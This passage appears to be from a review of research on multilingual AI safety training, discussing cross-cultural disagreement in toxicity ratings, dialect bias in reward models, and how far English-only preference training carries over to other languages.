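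Some of the differences come from knowing local words. A British post used "pikey", a slur for Travellers, and the majority in every country except Australia labelled it as hateful. But raters who live near the target group are not always stricter. Australians and Britons labelled a complaint about the attitude of Malays as hateful, while most Singaporean raters did not, although Malays are one of Singapore's main ethnic groups. Lee and colleagues did not compare ethnic groups within Singapore, so we can't tell whether Malay raters objected but were outvoted.

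The researchers also examined why countries disagreed on 400 of the 692 disputed posts. They most often attributed the disagreement to sarcasm, followed by raters' own opinions on divisive topics. Both also divide raters within a country, which may explain why agreement within each country was modest. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.34 in Singapore to 0.46 in the United States.

*D3CODE* (Davani, Díaz and colleagues, 2024), a broader study, found even less agreement. It had 4,309 people in 21 countries rate the offensiveness of 4,554 English items. The researchers grouped the countries into eight regions, and agreement within each region was only 0.09 to 0.14, barely above chance. The regions differed most on items that mentioned social groups, which are also the items that matter most for hate speech. The figures for *D3CODE* and CREHate are not directly comparable because the texts and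 questions differed, but both are evidence against treating a country or region as if it had one opinion.

These studies also show why language is a poor proxy for culture. All their raters worked in English, so pooling the ratings under "English" would have hidden every difference between countries. The Spanish part of RTP-LX concentrates on Spain, though most Spanish speakers live in the Americas, and the French part concentrates on France. The Aya prompts include an Arabic request for words that would offend a Lebanese person, and a Russian request for help training a dog to attack Ukrainians, which uses a slur for them. Many of the people targeted speak the language of the prompt. A developer can't tell from a preference dataset labelled only "Arabic" or "Russian" whether its raters would side with them, or even recognise the insult.

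### What a reward model does with disagreement

For *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers of six languages label just under 3,000 Reddit comments with the preceding conversation in view. When they examined the apparent disagreements, many turned out to be different but defensible readings of the same comment. This gives developers a reason to doubt that more careful raters would remove the disagreement.

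To see how training handles such a split, suppose ten people compare two replies to a request for a joke about a local festival. Reply A is funnier but contains a slur for a minority that two of the ten belong to. Those two and one other person prefer reply B. The other seven don't recognise the word or don't mind it, and prefer A.

If the developer takes a majority vote, the dataset records a single preference pair in which A wins. The loss for this pair keeps falling as A's score rises above B's, and the record contains no trace of the three people who objected. If the developer keeps all ten choices instead, the average loss is

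$$-0.7\,\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)\;-\;0.3\,\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two replies. This is smallest when $\sigma(r_A-r_B)=0.7$, which gives a gap of $\log(0.7/0.3)$, or about 0.85. The reward model now predicts the split correctly.

The next stage can exaggerate the split again. If the reference model is equally likely to give either reply, the exact solution to the RLHF objective makes A $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$ times as likely as B. With $\beta=1$, the split stays 7 to 3. With $\beta=0.5$, A is about 5.4 times as likely as B, and with $\beta=0.1$, about 4,800 times. A weak KL penalty therefore turns a 70% majority into near certainty, even if the developer kept every vote.

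The vote also leaves out how strongly people felt, since the seven who slightly preferred a joke and the two who felt insulted each count once. Ratings on a scale preserve some of this. If the eight other raters scored A's toxicity 1 out of 5 and the two minority raters scored it 5, the majority rating would be 1 and the average 1.8. Even then, an ordinary reward model has no information about who objected, so it cannot learn that the people whom the word describes find it worse than others do.

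Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety*, tested how much the way of handling disagreement among raters matters. They generated responses to gender-related prompts with a model that had no safety filtering, selected 1,761 prompt-response pairs, and translated them into German. Each of 1,095 participants in the United States and Germany rated five pairs on toxicity and four other qualities, which gave 27,375 ratings. Raters differed in 85.3% of cases, counting any difference on a five-point scale, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree".

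The researchers then combined the toxicity ratings in five ways and used DPO to train models on each version. The table shows how much toxicity changed on average after this training, across seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters.

| How the ratings were combined | Change in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Every rating kept | −0.242 |
| Average rating | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | −0.158 |
| First rater only | −0.146 |
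| Only pairs on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging the ratings did nearly as well as keeping them all, even though it produces only one label per pair, as majority voting does. This suggests that the minority's ratings contained useful information that majority voting discarded, although some of the advantage of keeping every rating could come from having more training examples, since each pair had about three ratings. Training only on unanimous pairs did poorly, but that result is harder to interpret because requiring full agreement removed most of the data.

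Ali and colleagues also trained separate models on ratings from different groups. On average, men rated the responses as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced text that was slightly more toxic, by 3.5 percentage points. How the researchers combined the ratings had a much larger effect. Neither women nor men agreed closely among themselves (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.38 within each group), so a model trained on one group's ratings still averages over people who disagree.

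This is useful evidence that the choice of raters affects the trained model, but the study covers two wealthy Western countries and one subject. GPT-4o-mini scored the trained models' output, and its scores matched those of human experts 85% of the time. However, it judged every group's model by a single standard of toxicity, even though the study's participants did not share one.

### Reclaimed words and dialect

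A word can be offensive in one use and friendly in another. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of "banana", which in South-East Asia disparages people of Asian descent who seem to have given up their culture for a Western one. It also mentions a Chinese swear word for the penis that can be used to praise someone with remarkable talent. A rater who sees such a word in a short response, with no information about the speakers, may have to guess which sense applies.

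Reclaimed words are slurs that members of the target group have begun to use for themselves, as many people have done with "queer". Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, warn that toxicity filters can misclassify these words and ordinary features of dialect, and so suppress legitimate speech. Preference training carries a similar risk. A chatbot belongs to none of these groups, so it may have good reason not to use a reclaimed slur unprompted. But a gay poet who asks it to edit a poem containing one may reasonably expect it to leave the word alone. If raters always prefer the version without the word, the trained model will tend to remove it.

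Reward models can also favour one dialect over another. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 of them on African American English (which they call African American Language). They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test, each with a preferred and a rejected response, and rewrote the texts in this dialect using grammar and spelling rules that African American speakers had checked. They then measured how often each reward model still gave the preferred response the higher score.

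Accuracy fell for all 17 models, by four percentage points on average and by as many as seven, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. Some errors concerned safety. One reward model favoured a refusal to reveal a partner's iPhone PIN when the question was in standard English, but favoured a response that supplied a number when the question became "What my partner iPhone PIN?"

All 17 models also gave lower scores to the responses in African American English than to the standard versions. This result is less certain, because the rewritten text may have sounded unnatural. In an earlier check, African American linguistics students had rated the naturalness of text produced with these spelling rules at only about 3 out of 5. When Mire and colleagues used 2,365 pairs of texts by human writers, mostly from social media, nine models scored the African American English version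 higher, six scored the standard version higher, and two showed no significant difference. However, those texts had no prompts, unlike the text reward models normally score. The loss of accuracy is therefore better established than a general tendency to score the dialect lower.

The reward models also gave higher scores to standard English replies to questions in African American English. It is less clear whether this harms users. Mire and colleagues cite a study in which African American speakers found a chatbot that used their dialect less trustworthy than a standard English one. A developer can reasonably let a model reply in standard English, but has no similar justification for using a reward model that is less accurate about safety when the text is in dialect.

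### One standard, local standards or personal ones

Ratings can show that people differ in what they find offensive, but a developer still has to decide whether a model should behave differently for different people. Davani and colleagues caution that these differences between groups need not lead to different moderation policies.

A shared standard can protect people whom a local majority looks down on. If most raters in a country saw nothing wrong with the question about the Badjao, training on their votes would teach a model to answer it. A general rule against justifying the exclusion of an ethnic group from school would apply however they voted. Outsiders can also check one rule in many languages more easily than many local rules.

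But whoever writes the shared standard can easily mistake their own norms for universal ones. Yong and colleagues reviewed safety papers published between 2020 and 2024 and found that 50.6% of those studying only English never named the language, while every paper that studied another language named it. Ali and colleagues similarly object that Constitutional AI bypasses disagreement among the people who will use the model by fixing the principles in advance.

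Separate standards for each culture would work better for the Persian insult and the Singaporean posts. But in the Thai example, raters who dislike disrespect towards the royal family could teach a model to avoid explaining what the monarchy's critics believe, as well as to avoid insulting the family, because a toxicity score does not distinguish an insult from a political taboo. Agreement within regions was also low in *D3CODE*, so a regional standard would still conflict with many people's judgments in that region.

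Another approach is to preserve the differences. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (2026) describes pluralistic alignment as the idea that training should account for people's varying values instead of assuming one correct answer. In the distributional version, developers try to match the spread of a model's outputs to the spread of values in a population. This makes sense for questions on which people disagree, but it works badly for slurs, because a model that copied the invented vote would use the slur in seven replies out of ten.

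Developers could also adjust a model to each user. Diaconescu, Slănină and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Global Norm*, tested this idea with PRISM, a dataset that links people to their ratings of chatbot responses. They calculated each user's sensitivity to six kinds of toxicity, including insults, profanity and threats, as

$$s_{u,c}=\frac{\sum_r d_{u,r}\,\tau_c(r)}{\sum_r d_{u,r}},\qquad d_{u,r}=1-\frac{\rho_{u,r}}{100}$$

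Here $\rho_{u,r}$ is the rating from 0 to 100 that user $u$ gave response $r$, so $d_{u,r}$ is larger when the user liked the response less. The term $\tau_c(r)$ is the score Perspective API gave that response for toxicity of kind $c$. The sensitivity $s_{u,c}$ is high if the responses a user disliked tended to be toxic in that way.

The researchers then tried seven ways of adjusting Llama 3.1 8B for each user without retraining it. Some changed the prompt, some changed the model's calculations during generation, and some picked the most suitable of several finished responses. The researchers measured the gap between the toxicity scores of the new response and those of the response the user had liked best. All seven methods narrowed this gap, by 28% to 47%.

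The best method added safety instructions and examples to the prompt, but much of its gain came from making the text milder for everyone. It was among the worst at changing the text most where a particular user was most sensitive. Results also varied between demographic groups, and in one case the adjustment moved the model further from users' preferences.

The sensitivity measure also has a weakness, because it depends on which responses each person happened to see. Someone who saw only responses with insult scores of 0.1 would get a sensitivity of 0.1, however much they hated insults. Diaconescu and colleagues acknowledge that their profiles are only a proxy, inferred from automatic scores rather than by asking users. Asking users would be a simple improvement, at least for swearing and crude jokes.

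Personal settings suit language that affects only the person reading it. They work poorly for the question about the Badjao, because an answer that the user enjoys can still demean Badjao people. For such cases, a developer still needs a shared rule and raters who know the local words and history well enough to apply it.

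## Experiments on whether training in one language carries over to others

Experiments on whether training on English judgements changes a model's output in other languages seem to conflict. In one, training on English preference pairs nearly eliminated toxic continuations across 17 languages. In another, training on English judgements made a model refuse many more harmful requests in English, but made almost no difference on average in five low-resource languages. Part of the conflict comes from how the researchers chose languages and scored answers.

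### Toxic continuations after training on English pairs

Li and colleagues report the strongest carry-over. They used DPO to train six models on their English pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, then ran the standard test of 25 continuations per opening on RTP-LX openings in 17 languages. The table shows averages over the 17 languages.

| Model (parameters) | Toxicity probability before | Toxicity probability after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
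|---|---|---|---|---|
| mGPT (1.3 billion) | 46.8% | 3.9% | 18.7 | 23.7 |
| BLOOM (1.7 billion) | 45.6% | 6.3% | 18.6 | 25.4 |
| BLOOM (7.1 billion) | 49.2% | 14.5% | 19.1 | 21.6 |
| Llama 2 (7 billion) | 55.5% | 21.4% | 14.3 | 17.0 |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 64.2% | 20.1% | 16.3 | 19.9 |
| Aya 23 (8 billion) | 56.8% | 23.2% | 15.8 | 18.3 |

If every continuation were equally and independently likely to be toxic, mGPT's result would mean a drop from about one toxic continuation in 40 to one in 630, and Llama 3's would mean a drop from about one in 25 to one in 110. Many of the openings are abusive, so the rates in ordinary use should be lower.

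The larger models improved less, and Li and colleagues think the training method is the likely reason. They adjusted every parameter of the two smallest models but trained the others with adapters, which left more than 98% of the parameters unchanged. To check this, they trained the smaller BLOOM model both ways for the same number of steps, and the version with adapters stayed more toxic. But they did not train a larger model without adapters, so size could also be a factor.

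Training also made the text less fluent. Perplexity, which measures how improbable a text is according to another language model, rose for all six models. Some of this rise may be harmless, because about 40% of the openings contain toxic words, which often makes an abusive continuation more predictable than one that changes the subject. For mGPT, a higher learning rate, which changes the parameters more at each step, reduced toxicity further but raised perplexity.

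The larger models' continuations became more repetitive too. In Aya 23, the proportion of distinct two-word sequences fell from 0.78 to 0.66, while mGPT's barely changed. Li and colleagues checked general ability in only one model, the larger BLOOM, and its scores on knowledge and common-sense tests in Vietnamese, Russian, Hindi and Chinese stayed almost the same after the training.

Less toxic continuations can still be strange. One prompt contains a threat to kill gay people. After training, mGPT continued the Spanish version as a news report about the deaths of some young people. It continued the Chinese version by promising to put the victims on trial, then telling them they had done nothing wrong. The model had learned from the training pairs to avoid abuse, but not how to respond to a threat.

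The effect was strongest in Romance and Germanic languages such as Spanish and Dutch, and weakest in Hindi, Korean, Czech and Arabic. Of the 17 languages, those four had the least text in mGPT's pre-training data, but they also differ more from English, so Li and colleagues cannot say how much each factor matters. Their analysis of the model's neurons suggests that training suppresses the same few neurons in every language. If so, carry-over would depend on how similarly the model represents English and the other language.

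The experiment included no low-resource languages because Perspective API, which scored the continuations, did not cover them. Li and colleagues also did not analyse how much culture-specific toxicity fell, so training could have failed to reduce insults that only local readers recognise without this showing in the averages.

### Training on inoffensive text alone

In *Breaking mBad!* (2025), Beniwal, Kim and colleagues also tried to reduce toxicity across languages, but with supervised fine-tuning instead of preference pairs. They took toxic sentences in nine languages, each with a neutral rewrite. They trained four models on 300 of the neutral sentences in a single language, then asked the models to complete toxic sentences in all nine. The study has 504 configurations, including untrained baselines and models trained on several languages. In 288 of the configurations, a model trained in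 one language is tested in another.

The results for Aya Expanse, an eight-billion-parameter model, varied greatly with the training language. Before training, its average toxicity score was 22.2 on a scale from 0 to 100. Training on Spanish lowered the average across the nine languages by 9.8 points, and training on German lowered it by 8.9. Training on English raised it by 2.2 points, on Chinese by 7.4, and on Hindi by 8.4. Training on Spanish reduced toxicity in English by 16.8 points, compared with 1.8 for training on English itself.

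Beniwal and colleagues attribute the pattern to similarities in script and to each language's share of the pre-training data. Neither factor explains why English did so much worse than Spanish and German, since all three use the Latin alphabet and English usually has the largest share of the data.

The method may have been too weak. Training on Chinese made the model's Chinese output more toxic by 15.3 points, and training on Hindi made its Hindi output more toxic by 6.8 points, so neither produced an improvement that could carry over. Fine-tuning on neutral sentences makes such sentences more probable, but unlike DPO, it never shows the model a toxic sentence as the worse choice. These results are therefore weak evidence about preference training.

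### Refusal after training on English judgements

In *The Language Barrier*, Shen, Tan and colleagues (2024) studied compliance with harmful requests. They started from the seven-billion-parameter base version of Llama 2 and used Anthropic's preference data, which Bai and colleagues had collected from English-speaking workers. They trained some versions on only the English data or only a machine translation of it into Kamba, a language of Kenya, and others on combined translations into ten languages. They used supervised fine-tuning and then RLHF with PPO.

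The researchers machine-translated the harmful test prompts, translated the answers back into English, and had GPT-4 classify each answer as harmful, harmless or irrelevant. The table gives the harmful-response rate, in percent. The other high-resource languages are Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French, and the low-resource ones are Hausa, Igbo, Kamba, Halh Mongolian and Urdu.

| Training | English | Four other high-resource languages | Five low-resource languages |
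|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 | 75.3 | 80.4 |
| English SFT | 43 | 71.3 | 81.6 |
| English RLHF | 60 | 70.3 | 79.2 |
| Kamba RLHF | 82 | 72.8 | 80.8 |
| SFT on all ten languages | 52 | 58.8 | 70.6 |
| RLHF on all ten languages | 63 | 66.8 | 78.0 |

English RLHF lowered the rate of offensive output by 26 percentage points in English, by five in the other high-resource languages, and by about one on average in the low-resource languages. Carry-over was poor even into Spanish and French, which had plenty of pre-training text. Results varied widely among the low-resource languages, with the rate falling from 89% to 78% in Hausa but rising from 74% to 83% in Kamba.

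Part of this instability probably comes from the scoring. Shen and colleagues left irrelevant answers out of the harmful-response rate. After English RLHF, only about a quarter of the model's answers in low-resource languages were relevant, so the rate covers a small and possibly unusual part of its output. Errors in translating the prompts and answers add noise, and the researchers could not afford a careful human evaluation.

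RLHF on Kamba data did not help even in Kamba, where the harmful-response rate rose from 74% to 78%. This suggests that the difficulty goes beyond carry-over between languages. Shen and colleagues conclude that the model saw too little low-resource text in pre-training to benefit from later safety training. They tested this with ALMA, a version of Llama 2 with additional multilingual pre-training. After fine-tuning on all ten languages, ALMA's harmful-response rate was 2.4 points lower than Llama 2's in both the low-resource and high-resource languages, so the extra pre-training did not narrow the gap between the two groups.

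Reinforcement learning worked badly in this experiment. With data in all ten languages, the RLHF model was more harmful in every language than the model with supervised fine-tuning alone. With English data only, RLHF did much worse than supervised fine-tuning in English and slightly better on average in the other languages. The reward model was probably the cause. After training on all ten languages, it picked the preferred response 63.3% of the time in high-resource languages and 49.4% of the time in low-resource ones, where guessing would give 50%. PPO then pushed the language model towards answers that had scored well more or less by chance. The labels may also have contributed, since Bai and colleagues often disagreed with their workers' choices. The experiment is good evidence that RLHF fails with a poor reward model, but weak evidence of how well it could work with a good one.

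### Refusal in 12 European languages

Krasnodębska and colleagues found much stronger carry-over for refusal. They started from public versions of Llama 3.1 that other developers had altered through abliteration, which stops a model from refusing by removing from its calculations a pattern that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. They then used DPO to teach the models to refuse again, with either 2,889 pairs in English alone or 2,889 pairs in each of 12 languages. They tested the models on 1,400 new harmful prompts per language.

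The table gives average harmful-response rates in percent. Krasnodębska and colleagues classed English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese as high-resource, and Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovene, Lithuanian and Latvian as low-resource.

| Version of Llama 3.1 | 8B, high-resource | 8B, low-resource | 70B, high-resource | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.0 | 18.5 | 1.6 | 4.4 |
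| With refusal removed | 59.8 | 59.0 | 67.2 | 68.7 |
| After English-only DPO | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.2 | 9.1 |
| After DPO in 12 languages | 1.1 | 6.0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that English training alone does not ensure safety in other languages. Their 70-billion-parameter model supports this conclusion, since after English-only training it still answered 19.8% of harmful prompts unsafely in Slovene and 13.5% in Slovak. The smaller model's results support it less well. English-only training cut that model's overall rate of unsafe answers from 59.4% to 2.5%, lower than the 3.5% it reached with all 12 languages. The 12-language versions also had 12 times as much training data, which may partly explain why the larger model did better with 12 languages than with English alone.

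After English-only training, the smaller model answered in the language of the question much less often, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovene. An English refusal counts as safe in the harmful-response rate, even if the person who asked in Slovak cannot read it. The larger model almost always answered in the user's language. This may explain why English training seemed to work better on the smaller model, which could refuse in English, as it had learned to, without having to switch languages.

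Training in a single language other than English also carried over, but unevenly. The model trained only on Latvian pairs answered 8.1% of the Latvian prompts unsafely, but 35% of the English ones. The model trained only on English pairs answered unsafely 0.9% of the time in English and 6.2% in Latvian. Models trained the same way had similar rates in related languages, such as Polish and Czech.

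The starting point probably made the task easier than it was for Shen and colleagues' model. Llama 3.1 had already been through safety training before abliteration, and its original versions refused most of the harmful prompts in all 12 languages. Training on English pairs may have restored a behaviour the model had once learned in several languages. The trained models also kept their scores on a multiple-choice knowledge test, but that test does not measure whether a model refuses harmless requests.

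### Why Swahili scores stayed so high

In *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*, researchers at Tongji University and Shanghai AI Laboratory tested how well several training methods work in languages absent from the training data. They trained models on queries in English, Chinese, Arabic and Bengali. GPT-4o wrote a safe and an unsafe response to each query. They tested the models on 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, including Swahili and Javanese.

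For Qwen-3-8B, the failure rate in Swahili was 94.9% before training, 96.2% after supervised fine-tuning and 94.9% after DPO. The researchers counted an answer as a failure if it was unsafe or invalid (unnatural or irrelevant to the question), so these rates don't necessarily mean that the model complied with almost every harmful request.

A version trained with the researchers' own method had a Swahili failure rate of 63.8%, made up of 57.1 percentage points of invalid answers and 6.7 of unsafe ones. The researchers attribute the high rate to Qwen's weak ability to write Swahili. They don't give the same breakdown for supervised fine-tuning and DPO, so the figures don't show how often models trained with those methods gave harmful answers.

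DPO also did little for Qwen in languages it handles better. The failure rate in English fell only from 13.7% to 9.2%, even though English was in the training data. As with Shen and colleagues' reward model, there was little improvement in the training languages to carry over to others.

Llama 3 is a more informative test because it rarely gave invalid answers. The table shows its failure rates, in percent, for languages not in the training data.

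| Language | Before training | After SFT | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 22.5 | 3.5 | 2.9 |
| Korean | 17.5 | 4.8 | 1.9 |
| Javanese | 39.4 | 6.4 | 6.7 |
| Swahili | 69.5 | 50.8 | 53.3 |

Refusal carried over well to Italian and Korean, and also to Javanese, which the researchers class as low-resource. It carried over poorly to Swahili. On a second set of prompts, DPO even raised the Swahili rate, from 65.2% to 68.2%. A label such as "low-resource" is therefore too broad to predict how well refusal will carry over to a particular language.

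Supervised fine-tuning also lowered Llama 3's average score on a multilingual knowledge test from 48.2% to 17.7%, which is worse than guessing among four options. DPO lowered it only to 41.5%. A developer would probably not accept the model trained with supervised fine-tuning, however rarely it gave harmful answers.

The researchers' own method, self-distillation, worked much better on Llama 3. One copy of the model receives a harmful query in both English and another language, with an instruction to reason in English and answer in the other language. A second copy receives only the query in the other language, and training makes its word probabilities match the first copy's. The method needs no example responses or preference labels. The best version cut the Swahili failure rate to 4.1%, although its training data didn't include Swahili either, and left the knowledge score unchanged. Llama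 3 was therefore capable of refusing in Swahili, despite its poor results after DPO. The method depends on a model that already refuses reliably in English, and it trains the model to refuse the same kinds of queries in other languages.

### Reward models in other languages

A developer could also reuse only the reward model. In *Cross-lingual Transfer of Reward Models in Multilingual Alignment*, Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) compared reward models trained on about 86,000 English preference pairs with others trained on machine translations of the same pairs. They used two three-billion-parameter base models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. They tested the reward models in Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese by measuring how often each gave the better of two responses the higher score.

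The English reward models beat those trained in the target language in all eight comparisons, by 3 to 4% on average. Most of this advantage came from reasoning questions, where the gap reached 26.7 percentage points in Chinese. On safety questions, the English reward models led by only 0.2 to 4.5 points. They were worse at judging ordinary chat in Chinese, by 14.0 points for Llama and 11.1 for Qwen.

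For offensive output, absolute accuracy on safety questions is more useful than the lead. The English reward model built on Llama chose correctly 90.2% of the time in English, 89.3% in Spanish, 84.3% in Korean and 82.6% in Chinese. The last three are good results for a model with no preference data in those languages. But the test was translated from an English benchmark, so it probably contained few insults specific to Korea or China.

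Hong and colleagues explain the advantage by comparing the models' internal representations before and after training. Training on English preserved the differences between languages best, while training on Korean made the representations most alike. Translation errors are another possible cause, because only the English reward models learned from the original text. Hong and colleagues did not test a reward model trained on comparisons by Korean speakers, which might do better than those trained on the English text or its translations.

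Refusal can still carry over poorly despite this success, because judging a response is a different task from writing one. If someone asks in Korean for a joke that demeans migrant workers, a reward model is given two finished replies and only has to score the one that declines above the one that tells the joke. The language model has to recognise the problem in the request and begin a refusal on its own.

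English-only RLHF also doesn't use the reward model's ability to score Korean text. Because the prompts are in English, the responses it scores are usually in English too. To benefit from the reward model's Korean ability, a developer has to give the language model Korean prompts during training.

Hong and colleagues ran a similar experiment with DPO. They translated 10,000 prompts into each target language and had Qwen2.5-7B write four responses to each. A reward model picked the best and worst responses, and the researchers trained Qwen on these pairs. Using the English reward model raised Qwen's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo by up to 9.3 percentage points, with the largest gain in Spanish. These models did at least as well as those trained with target-language reward models. The test measured how well the models followed instructions, so it is not evidence that they refused harmful requests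 or avoided slurs.

The difference in languages explains most of the remaining conflict with Shen and colleagues. Hong and colleagues tested four languages with plenty of text, while the reward model that did no better than guessing was tested in languages such as Igbo and Kamba. An English reward model is a sensible starting point for Italian, but a developer should measure its accuracy in Igbo before using it there.

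### Toxic wording compared with refusal

Li and colleagues suggest that carry-over depends on the task, and that toxic wording is easier to suppress across languages than compliance with harmful requests. This is plausible because a model may represent abusive words similarly in many languages, so making them less likely in one could make them less likely in all. Refusing a harmful request also requires the model to understand what the user wants.

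The best support comes from comparing two experiments that trained the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 with adapters. In Li and colleagues' experiment, DPO on English toxicity pairs reduced the model's toxicity probability by 61% across 17 languages. In the other, RLHF on English judgements reduced its harmful-response rate in Chinese, Spanish, Portuguese and French by only 7%. The model was the same and those four languages were among the 17, so neither the model nor a lack of text in those languages can explain the gap. But the training data and algorithms differed, and the RLHF reduced the harmful-response rate by only 30% even in English.

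The scoring also favours toxicity training. Suppose a trained model responds to a Hindi request for insults with a few unrelated words. Perspective API would give this a low toxicity score, so Li and colleagues would count it as a success. Shen and colleagues would call it irrelevant and leave it out. The self-distillation researchers would call it invalid and count it as a failure. These rules could explain some of the apparent difference between toxicity and refusal, particularly in languages that a model writes badly.

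Other results contradict a simple division between refusal and toxicity reduction. English DPO restored refusal in 12 languages in the smaller Llama 3.1 model, and Llama 3 learned to refuse in Javanese without any Javanese training data. Toxicity reduction can fail to carry over, as when Beniwal and colleagues' English training made text in other languages more toxic on average.

Krasnodębska and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison, because they measured both behaviours in the same trained models. On prompts from two toxicity benchmarks, the rate of harmful output fell from roughly 20% to below 5% in every training set-up, and the choice of training languages made little difference. On harmful requests, the choice mattered more for the larger model, whose overall rate was 5.1% after English-only training and 0.5% after training in all 12 languages. This gives modest support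 to the idea that toxic wording is easier to suppress, since the toxicity rate started much lower and had less room to vary.

How well a model knows the language explains at least as much. Toxicity training worked least well in the languages with the least text in mGPT's pre-training data. Refusal training worked poorly in Igbo and Kamba, and Qwen could barely produce a valid answer in Swahili. Differences in language knowledge also help explain why the studies of low-resource languages disagree. Krasnodębska and colleagues count Polish and Czech as low-resource, but both have far more text available than Kamba. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to train one model on English pairs of both kinds and measure both behaviours in the same languages, with native speakers checking the answers.

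Most of these experiments used DPO, often with machine-generated responses or labels, so there is little evidence about reinforcement learning from native speakers' judgements. The DPO results could overstate or understate how well reinforcement learning would carry over. Dang and colleagues found that it carried over better than DPO for general quality, but the PPO experiment here had some of the weakest carry-over. That experiment relied on American workers' choices, machine translation and an inaccurate reward model, so a developer can't use it to predict what would happen if Hausa speakers judged a model's Hausa.

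## Experiments that train on each language's own data

Because training on English alone works unevenly, several groups have trained models on data in the languages they want to cover. All report large falls in harmful or toxic output. It is less clear whether the data must come from speakers of the language or can be translated, and how many harmless requests the trained models refuse. None of these groups had native speakers choose the better response in each training pair, so less of the data came from people than the phrase "own-language data" suggests.

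### Native speakers' prompts in six languages

Aakanksha and colleagues started from the prompts that native speakers wrote for the Aya dataset. They trained Aya 23 in English, French, Spanish, Hindi, Russian and Arabic, the six languages covered by both the dataset and the model.

The training data included 600 human-written prompts, 100 per language, half about global harms and half about local ones. The researchers expanded these into 5,457 preference pairs using machine-written variations and GPT-4's choices. They then added 30,000 pairs on general topics, so that safety data made up about 15% of the total. They considered this mix closer to how developers train real products than using harmful prompts alone.

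The experiments compared SFT on the preferred responses, DPO, and SFT followed by DPO. To give every language the same test, the English prompts were translated into the other five languages, and GPT-4 classified the answers. SFT cut harmful responses by 56.6%, and SFT followed by DPO cut them by 54.7%. On 200 ordinary instructions, GPT-4 preferred the SFT model's answers to the original model's 67.4% of the time, and those of the model trained with SFT and then DPO 71% of the time. Adding DPO after SFT therefore improved general quality slightly but did not further reduce harmful responses.

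DPO applied directly to the original model did worse than SFT followed by DPO on both measures. Its harmful-response rate was about ten percentage points higher, and it won only 48% of the general comparisons. All the trained models were also worse at translation than the original.

On the native speakers' own prompts, harmful responses fell most in Arabic (79.0%) and Hindi (72.4%) and least in French (32.1%). Aakanksha and colleagues report in their preprint that harmful responses to local prompts in French increased, and that they could not explain why.

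The researchers also had native speakers judge a sample of the answers. The table shows the percentage that each judge considered harmful.

| Version of Aya 23 | GPT-4 | Native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8 | 56.7 |
| SFT | 11.2 | 25.6 |
| DPO | 22.3 | 38.3 |
| SFT then DPO | 14.4 | 30.5 |

Aakanksha and colleagues cite the 67% to 82% agreement between GPT-4 and native speakers as support for using GPT-4. The agreement supports their ranking of the methods, since both judges put the four models in the same order, but not GPT-4's absolute figures, because native speakers found about twice as much harm. By the native speakers' count, SFT followed by DPO reduced harmful responses by 46%, but almost a third of the model's answers to these prompts were still harmful. GPT-4 also chose the training pairs, so a kind of insult it fails to detect would be absent from both the training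 signal and the main test.

### Training on local harms alone

Aakanksha and colleagues then trained models on only the global prompts or only the local ones, again mixed with general data. The table shows the percentage of responses that were harmful.

| Method and test prompts | Trained on global harms | Trained on local harms | Trained on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, global prompts | 12.7 | 11.0 | 12.6 |
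| SFT, local prompts | 11.4 | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| SFT then DPO, global prompts | 12.2 | 8.0 | 12.9 |
| SFT then DPO, local prompts | 10.7 | 7.6 | 10.6 |

With SFT followed by DPO, training on local harms reduced global harms by 77.8% from the original model's level, while training on global harms reduced them by 66.2%. If this held generally, developers should collect culture-specific prompts even if they care only about global harms. The preprint lists this result among its main findings. The published version lists only the weaker claim that training on either kind of harm helps reduce the other, though the table is unchanged.

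The caution is justified, because the difference is only about four harmful answers in 100 with DPO and fewer than two without it. The model trained on both kinds did worst of the three on global prompts after DPO, although mixing in local examples should have helped if they really taught more. Chance variation between training runs could produce this pattern, and the researchers give only one figure for each combination. The prompt writers also often mislabelled prompts as local or global, and GPT-4 did the scoring.

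It's more plausible that local examples help with global harms too. A Hindi prompt in the dataset asks how to threaten Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste system, into leaving school. A model that learns to refuse this also learns something about threats in general.

In *SafeWorld*, Yin, Qiu and colleagues offer separate evidence for this. They used DPO to train a seven-billion-parameter model on 45,746 pairs about cultural norms and laws in 50 countries, such as the rule that a green hat is an offensive gift in China. In some pairs, the rejected response handled the request wrongly, for example by helping without a warning, and in others it cited a false norm. The training raised the share of harmless answers from 59.3% to 96.5% on prompts from Anthropic's preference data, and from 74.2% to 80.2% on BeaverTails, another general safety test. The model's score on a general knowledge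 test barely changed.

However, the starting model had only been through supervised fine-tuning, so ordinary safety pairs might have worked just as well. The queries that Yin and colleagues print are in English, and a model can learn about a culture without training in its language.

### Singlish posts and a method that needs no pairs

In *Safe at the Margins*, Lim, Khoo and colleagues (2025) trained SEA-Lion, a version of Llama 3 adapted to Southeast Asian languages, on posts in Singlish, an English creole spoken in Singapore that draws on Chinese, Malay and Tamil. They took the posts from a local forum and Singaporean sections of Reddit and placed them in conversational templates.

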